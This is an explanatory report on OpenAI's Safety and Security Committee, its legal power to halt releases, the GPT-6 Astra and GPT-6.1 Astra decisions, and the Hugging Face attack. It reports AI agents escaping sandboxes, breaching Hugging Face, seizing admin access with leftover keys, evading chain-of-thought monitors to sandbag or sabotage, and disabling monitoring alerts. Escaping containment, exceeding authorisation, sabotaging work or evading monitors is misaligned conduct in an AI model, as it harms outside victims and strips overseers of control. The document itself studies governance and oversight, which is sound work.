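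Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from the Musk trial showed that D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee, personally held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. These ties do not prove that anyone would vote for an unsafe release. But the memorandum lets OpenAI's board decide which of its directors are independent, and Not For Private Gain worried that the board would take too narrow a view of what could compromise a director's independence.

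### What would count as a breach

The clearest breach would be if the company released a model that the committee had halted. The Foundation could then sue the company under the contract that contains the approval right, but the Foundation's board would ordinarily decide whether to sue, and nine of its 11 members also sit on the company's board. Bonta could go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which both sides accepted as the forum for disputes. The Foundation is the only OpenAI entity that is a party to the memorandum, so his claim under it would be against the Foundation for failing to preserve its own committee's power.

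A resolution abolishing the power to halt releases would also be a breach, because under paragraph 11 the committee "will continue to have" that power. Whether a smaller change would be a breach is harder to judge. The Foundation must give California advance notice of "material changes to the SSC's authority", but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. By contrast, Bonta gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its special share rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those four changes, but not changes to the committee.

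The hypothetical six-to-five vote might not breach the memorandum, because replacing a committee's members does not change its authority. Delaware's requirement is broader, covering "significant changes in corporate governance", and Jennings could argue that replacing the safety committee's members is one. She and Bonta could also argue that directors who removed the members to protect revenue had breached their duty to the nonprofit's mission, but they would have to prove that motive.

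It would also be hard to prove that directors had let commercial pressure sway a safety decision. Directors can always give reasons that refer to the mission, and the agreements do not require the committee to record how it reached a decision. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to demand such records, made at the time of the decision. Without them, an attorney general would probably have to rely on board papers, emails and testimony. The company's other stockholders might try to enforce the certificate themselves, but the certificate requires directors to ignore those stockholders' financial interests.

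The committee can halt a release but has no duty to, so it would not break any specific term by never using this power. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could, in principle, still intervene if the committee failed to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, because its members owe their duties to the mission. Jennings and Bonta could already oversee the nonprofit as a charity in 2024, and the agreements also gave them specific terms to enforce. Members of the public are the beneficiaries, but they still cannot sue under the memorandum because they are not parties to it.

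### The case that the terms are unenforceable

The day after the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified about two formal requests, which is some evidence against that, but he gave few details. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind Not For Private Gain, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that some commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could be "words on paper". He particularly wanted the committee to hire staff.

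The agreements require the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the personnel and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. But in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd because the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety. But he was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the Foundation oversees the company.

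One of OpenAI's commitments may not be legally binding. Its charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation, promises that the company will stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and will help it instead. The agreements require the company to use the charter as its guide, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise would have to be in the certificate to be legally binding, and it is not. The power to halt a release has a firmer basis because it appears in the memorandum and in Jennings's conditions, and the approval right is also supposed to be in a contract.

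OpenAI has defended the structure in general terms. Altman called it "nonprofit in control", according to MLex's *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval* (2025). *Our structure* makes the larger claim that the arrangement offers "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI did not answer when the news organization CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

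The attorneys general have pointed to their own powers. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure "safety will be prioritized" and would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Neither side can end the California memorandum alone, although a later attorney general could agree to release OpenAI from it. It sets no fines for a breach and no deadline for correcting one, and a judge would have to choose the remedy.

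The memorandum gives California regular access to OpenAI. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. The Safety and Security Committee has no such obligation, so Bonta could go a year without hearing from Kolter unless Bonta asked to. In November 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over a cyberattack by OpenAI's models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum.

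## Two release decisions at OpenAI in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

The agreements with Delaware and California let the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, but OpenAI's staff prepare releases under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework gives all final decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and the committee has no fixed step to complete before a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyberattacks, and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In its main announcements about the two models, OpenAI did not say what the committee had seen, approved or demanded.

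### From test result to launch

The second version of the framework, dated April 15, 2025, was still in force in September 2026. It covers three dangers, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

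OpenAI first decides whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major new AI agents that only employees will use, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal council, decides doubtful cases.

Staff then run automated tests against preset scores that would indicate a dangerous capability, and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group considers the test scores, but they don't determine its decision. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer look, which may include tests by outside experts.

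If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also covers the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

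The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions on the group's behalf. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI did not name the members in the framework.

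The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports from Leadership, but it gives the power to reverse a decision to "the Board", not the committee. The committee can therefore act before or after a launch, but the framework doesn't require management to wait for it.

OpenAI wrote this before its 2025 restructuring gave it two main boards, and the framework does not make clear which of them can now reverse a decision. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, refers readers to the same appendix for how the company governs releases.

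The committee's role in setting the rules also seems to have shrunk. In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve its safety and security framework. Under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision under the usual process. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises only to present important changes to the committee "for oversight". The committee may still approve these documents in practice, but neither requires its approval.

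### GPT-6 Astra: from August 7 to September 3

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new controls, while other work on the model continued.

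The framework's more drastic rule for a Critical cyber model required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contained no such standard and gave examples of safeguards only for High models. A commentary on that version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already objected that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

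OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on August 7 were the missing standard, or that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, only failed to rule it out. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* describes OpenAI treating earlier models as having crossed a threshold in that same situation, "out of an abundance of caution". The framework lets the company judge for itself whether it has specified enough to resume work. A committee with a real say over the rules could have been asked to decide this.

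OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. It released Astra 16 days later under the old version. On September 29, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In early November, OpenAI's safety news page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its nine latest items, which went back to October 7.

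It is also unclear who did the testing. The Preparedness team was originally responsible for the technical work behind the reports. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built another from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this second test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the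 computer running it.

In the same post OpenAI wrote, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that watch for abuse, would have to catch what the model let through. The framework requires OpenAI to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but the company did not publish one for this test. A director who saw only the 91.5% figure would not have known whether Astra had passed comfortably or narrowly. OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it announced its judgment.

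Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributed everything to "we" and did not mention the group, the committee or either board. Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on September 3, nor the account of internal use in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions them. The public record therefore attributes the decision to the company's management, but it does not establish whether Altman made it himself or delegated it.

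The committee may still have been involved. Kolter's testimony in May suggested that management usually waits for the committee's final review, and if that was still the practice, the directors would have reviewed Astra before September 3. They may also have asked for some of the delay. OpenAI said it had held up parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also attributed the slower release to the company's own findings about the model. A delay requested by Kolter would have looked much the same to outsiders.

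The decision involved at least one risk that directors could reasonably have questioned. To catch unauthorized behavior, OpenAI relied partly on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In the *Safety overview*, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. OpenAI said that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a reasonable argument for release, but it depends on reliable tests of Astra's ordinary behavior.

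On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the system card to qualify the results of some of those tests. One test had given models a chance to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI explained how this test was related to Astra's training and added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The committee may have heard this before the release, but not if its briefing was closer to the September 1 post.

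OpenAI did limit the release. According to Axios, the model went first to a limited set of organizations in the company's Daybreak program, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend such conditions, but OpenAI did not say who had proposed them.

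### GPT-6.1 Astra: the release that did not happen

On September 28, Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the article, OpenAI made the decision because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do during tests. Earlier that month, OpenAI had named staying within those limits as one of GPT-6 Astra's main improvements.

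The framework does not count a model exceeding its instructions as one of its three dangers, but this behavior matters when the model has other dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches the High threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI must also show, at least before large-scale internal use, that it has safeguards against the model causing severe harm of its own accord. One acceptable argument is that the model consistently follows instructions that rule out harmful actions. Assuming GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable at cyberattacks as its predecessor, OpenAI could hardly have made that argument after these tests. It could have relied on monitoring and restricted access instead, so it was not forced to wait.

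The documents OpenAI has published since then do not make clear who made the decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It added that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee, but it did not say whether the directors had a role in this decision.

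OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious at the time. It had paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1, over concerns that they could escape restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The release delay did not apply to every GPT-6.1 model. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models by early November.

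Shelving a flagship model is good evidence that OpenAI's management will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but weak evidence about the committee's independence. If Altman and Kolter both wanted to wait, the committee had nothing to overrule, and if Kolter insisted on waiting while Altman objected, neither has said so publicly.

### Does the committee have the "final say"?

Press reports sometimes describe the committee as having the "final say" over OpenAI's releases. Other reports describe OpenAI's rules differently, partly because the rules changed. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, Leadership made the decisions and the board of directors had "a veto power". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*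 reported that under the 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group gives recommendations and management makes the final decisions.

The Decoder's description matches the framework. OpenAI uses the word "final" there for the Safety Advisory Group's rulings on which models are covered, its chair's decisions on the group's behalf, and Leadership's decisions on everything else, but never for the committee.

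The strongest support for "final say" is the California memorandum, which lets the committee halt a release that management has approved and that meets the company's own thresholds. The committee's refusal is final, at least until the full board changes the committee's members. But the committee can't order management to launch a model, so it doesn't make the final decision to release one. To decide every release, it would also need to have every release submitted to it. The unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company may require this, but the framework does not.

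OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight of the most serious risks under EU rules to the board of directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Safety and Security Committee's only stated role in that oversight is to see important changes to the framework.

### If the committee had objected on September 1

Suppose that on Tuesday, September 1, the committee objects to releasing Astra that Thursday. Its members, still the four directors OpenAI named in 2024, want better evidence that the monitors can catch a model that is trying to avoid detection. Altman considers the safeguards sufficient.

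Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman must give the committee, on request, the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the record that OpenAI must keep of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. But the framework does not suspend the launch while the committee reviews them, and it makes his decision final unless "the Board" reverses it.

If "the Board" means the Foundation's board, it had ten members on September 1, because Paul Christiano did not join until September 9. With all ten present, reversing the decision would take six votes. The committee has four, so it would need two of the six other directors, one of whom is Altman. If "the Board" now means the operating company's board, reversal would take five of nine votes, and the committee would have only three because Kolter has no vote there.

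Under the California memorandum, the committee can require OpenAI to halt the release without first persuading the board. This takes a majority of its members, which means three of the four if all attend. Altman would then need six votes on the Foundation's board to replace the committee's members, so he would have to win over all five other directors outside the committee.

The two documents therefore lead to different results when the board is evenly divided:

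| Foundation directors on the committee's side | If the board must reverse Altman's decision | If Altman must replace the committee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | The release goes ahead | He has the votes, and new members could lift the halt |
| 5 of 10 | The release goes ahead | The halt stands |
| 6 of 10 | The board stops the release | The halt stands |

If a director such as Bret Taylor or Sue Desmond-Hellmann sided with the committee, that vote would be enough to stop Astra's Thursday launch under the memorandum, but the launch could still go ahead under the framework. The memorandum should prevail, because the committee's power comes from the Foundation's board and a binding agreement with the state, while the framework is a company policy. The framework also omits that power without expressly removing it.

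Altman might argue that a rival had already released something as dangerous. The framework then lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can confirm this, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not cite this exception in *Path to Astra*, and the memorandum does not oblige the committee to accept it.

The framework would help the committee more if the objection were to OpenAI's own use of Astra, because it requires safeguards for a Critical model throughout development, while the memorandum's explicit power to halt covers releases. The committee could demand reports on Astra's use inside the company and ask the board to reverse a decision to continue. It would again need the six votes, unless the unpublished approval right extends to internal deployment.

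The *Frontier Governance Framework* would add little. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI documents why it considers the risk acceptable, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts. The committee has no role in that step. An objection from Kolter might make the justification harder to write, but would not prevent anyone from signing it.

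If the dispute lasted past Thursday, the committee would still have some chance to intervene. OpenAI planned to release the model to a limited group of customers first and to millions of ChatGPT users in the following days. The board could still reverse the launch under the framework, and the committee could order a halt to the wider release under the memorandum. OpenAI also ran Astra on servers it controlled or supplied through partners, so it could cut off access, which would be impossible if it had published the model's weights. But every day would add customers who depended on the model, and directors who had hesitated to delay the launch would probably be more reluctant to reverse it.

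The employees preparing the launch would also need to know about the halt. Their procedure ends with a decision by Altman or his delegate and contains no instruction to check with Kolter before they proceed.

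## The Hugging Face attack: harm from a model that had not been released

The Safety and Security Committee's clearest power is to halt a release. From July 11 to 13, 2026, about 700 AI agents using models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They ran code on its servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI did not plan to release the model that was mainly responsible, so the committee had no release to halt.

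The agents were taking tests of their skill at cyberattacks. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an "internal-only research model" about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called this stronger model "pre-release". The difference matters because the committee could expect to review a pre-release model before launch but might never see one that stayed inside the company.

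An unreleased model can also be harder to control than a released one. OpenAI gave three reasons in a November 18 post, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Researchers handle models that have not finished their safety training and reviews. They sometimes use larger setups than the public does, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on one mathematical problem. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

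### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July 11. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain, a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar of Texas, and ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated start exchanging messages on an internal server |
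| May 26 | Agents first get past OpenAI's barrier to the internet |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them is "not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash the internal server |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after patching the server |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack |
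| About July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The public therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Nobody could have told the committee who was behind it more than about a day before the announcement, and OpenAI's statements do not establish whether anyone told it in that time.

It matters more whether the committee heard about the earlier breaches while there was still time to prevent the attack. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had, and urged OpenAI to explain in its first annual report how it had kept the committee informed. Staff would have had to recognize the events as important before reporting them. One team noticed in May that agents from different sandboxes were communicating, but did not understand what this meant. The responders who advised on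 June 27 against stopping the tests may also have seen no reason to tell the directors.

The committee's involvement after the attack is better documented. On July 24, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI (2026) used almost the same words on its disclosure page. The advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated how the agents had behaved. Overseeing the review gave the directors a way to learn what had gone wrong, but it also made them responsible for a review that, to be thorough, would have to examine what they themselves had known.

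### What the committee could have ordered

If one of the responders had telephoned the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, on June 27, Kolter could certainly have asked questions. In 2024, OpenAI promised the committee regular technical reports on "current and future models", which would cover a model still in testing. It is much less clear whether the committee could have stopped the tests.

The Preparedness Framework would have given the committee little basis for intervening. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and it had not yet rated any model Critical for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), in July the agents were taking tests such as ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. That ability is close to the framework's definition of Critical.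 OpenAI therefore had to run a potentially dangerous test to find out whether the model required safeguards during development, and it ran the test with reduced safeguards, presumably to measure the model's full ability.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers even less of this period. OpenAI can face penalties under California's AI safety law for breaking this framework, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that it applies largely to models OpenAI deploys externally, while the Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment. The stricter Preparedness Framework therefore has weaker legal backing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, the public broadcaster KQED reported.

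The California memorandum would have given the committee its best argument for ordering the company to monitor every test, because the memorandum allows a halt to a release, which is a stronger measure. To stop the tests altogether, the committee would have needed its approval right to cover research. Outsiders cannot tell whether the right covers research, because OpenAI has not published the contract that contains it.

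An order to monitor the tests might well have prevented the attack, which a power over launches could not have done. OpenAI later admitted that it had not been monitoring the models' chain of thought during these tests. In October, it replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped in the recording, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the system with this attack in mind, so the replay was an easy test, but it does suggest that monitoring could have protected Hugging Face.

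The committee also had indirect influence, because it could have blocked Astra's release until OpenAI made its test environment safe. It had a reason to do so connected with Astra. Axios reported that in a separate test, another internal model from the Astra family found leftover signing keys and used them to give itself administrator access. But a threat to delay the next launch works only if management badly wants to launch soon. It would do nothing about a research model with no launch date, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee made such a threat.

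### Who decided on the pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28, two days after publishing its technical report on the attack. The executives who explained the measures were Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese said that staff could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes".

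The next pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent in training used a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and staff stopped the run after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers against the same kind of escape.

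OpenAI has also proposed a permanent check on training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its "aspirational north star" was for these documents to be safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a run is safe enough. By November 18, OpenAI counted safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

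| Measure | Dates in 2026 | Who acted or explained it | Did the committee decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Announced August 18 | Glaese and Pachocki explained the August measures | Not established |
| Hold on the largest planned run | Until August 28 | OpenAI announced the hold and the restart | Not established |
| Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Staff stopped the first run; OpenAI announced the wider pause | Not established |
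| Safety cases for training | Proposed September 28, introduced by November 18 | OpenAI published its own guidelines | Not established |

The evidence points to management in all four cases, but it is not conclusive. The committee could have pressed for any of these measures in private, even if an executive announced them. Management was also willing to put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI said in late November that the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and it called for common industry standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. The risk of losing out is a good reason for a common standard, and also a reason to want someone outside management involved in the next decision to pause.

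Four part-time directors could not have handled the September alert, which needed a response within minutes. They would have had more time to consider when to restart testing. OpenAI made that decision on July 7, August 28 and October 1, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days after the first decision. If OpenAI had needed the committee's consent to resume testing after a breach, the directors would have had to hear about the July 4 crash and ask whether patching one server was enough. They might have accepted the same assurances as everyone else, but someone would have had to give those assurances to the committee.

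Safety cases raise a similar question, because someone must accept or reject them. If the executives who want a run to continue also judge its safety case, writing the case may improve their reasoning without limiting their power. The committee could judge the cases for the largest runs, though it would need technical staff to do so properly.

### The November 18 post

OpenAI described its new system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after California sued. The system divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The last column of the table compares those stages with the power to halt in the California memorandum.

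| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Does the committee have an explicit power to halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | No |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), automated filters and monitoring | No |
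| External deployment | Customers and their systems | Alignment, automated filters and investigation of misuse | Yes, over the release |

A power over releases is least suited to the second stage, because a model used by employees can do a great deal of damage even if it is never released to customers. OpenAI regards the move out of the sandbox as a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reported, and first tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehavior. These precautions are sensible, but management alone decides on them unless the committee has a vote.

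At each stage, OpenAI decides whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach. In the post, OpenAI wrote that these judgments "may be reviewed with" the advisory group "and overseen by" the committee. "May be" most naturally applies to both bodies, which would mean that neither is certain to be involved. 日本時事新聞 instead reported that the advisory group sometimes checks the decisions while the committee oversees them, which would give the committee a firmer role, though it still would not make the decisions.

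The wording is weaker than in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI wrote that the committee "provides oversight" of Leadership's decisions, without the word "may". "Reviewed with" is also looser than "reviewed by", because a team can discuss its decision with the advisory group without submitting it for judgment. None of this wording resembles the approval right in the memorandum.

The post can reasonably be defended because it applies the committee's oversight to particular decisions about training and internal deployment, whereas in 2024 OpenAI promised the committee briefings on major releases and more general oversight of development. A company that makes many small safety decisions also can't send all of them to four part-time directors, and the word "may" in the post allows for that. But OpenAI could have required the committee to review the important ones, such as any decision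 to let a frontier model leave the sandbox for use by employees. Without such a threshold, management can choose which decisions the committee sees.

OpenAI now has the technical means to stop training quickly if ordered to. 日本時事新聞 reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works on the servers that run the model, so it does not require each researcher to have written a stop function. If the committee had authority over training, its orders would be easy to carry out and hard for an individual team to evade.

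The Safety Advisory Group has a firmer role in deciding what the public learns. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing incidents, and the company published six reports with it. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if there is disagreement, the advisory group decides, 日本時事新聞 reported. This helps employees who want to raise a concern, but management appoints the members of the group that makes the final decision.

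### California's complaint

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. In the complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, Bonta alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

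Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight". He says the company had assured the public that it constantly monitored such tests, but in the weeks before the attack "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. He also accuses it of breaking its own internal policies. These allegations concern how staff and software supervised tests. The opening paragraphs, which summarize the state's case, mention neither the Safety and Security Committee nor the 2025 memorandum, and neither of the two claims is for a breach of the memorandum.

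Suing over misleading statements instead of the memorandum has practical advantages. The memorandum binds only the Foundation and provides for no fines, while a claim over misleading statements can be brought against the company that made them. The attack on Hugging Face also does not show that the Foundation had taken any power away from its committee. The summary calls both organizations "OpenAI" and does not separate the company's failure to run tests safely from any failure of the Foundation to supervise it. If the Foundation argues in its defense that it ran no tests, the state may have to show what the Foundation's directors knew and did. The committee's records could then become evidence even though the state did not sue over the committee.

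The complaint also contains the largest count of incidents so far. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautioned that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but a committee that oversees model development should have known about the pattern, and the lawsuit might reveal whether it did.

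Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. When his office served a subpoena in October, OpenAI said it would provide information about the attack and how it responded. The memorandum already required senior staff to be available to his office every quarter. If Bonta's account is right, those meetings did not give him what he needed. That would be a poor sign for directors who also rely on what management chooses to tell them.

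Some of the allegations concern models used inside OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited the company's early October disclosure that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is a serious problem for the second stage of OpenAI's system, which relies on monitoring once a model has left the sandbox.

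The state wants the court to order monitoring systems and secure test environments, Engadget reported. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter most, because it would let a judge impose conditions on testing that the committee has no clear power to impose.

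OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the company's published investigations and stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta have indeed also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but that does not answer the accusations that OpenAI's staff saw warnings and carried on, and that its public assurances were misleading.

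The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court had ruled on either claim by November 17. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators later that week, and one of them, METR, will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

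## How OpenAI's committee finds out what management knows

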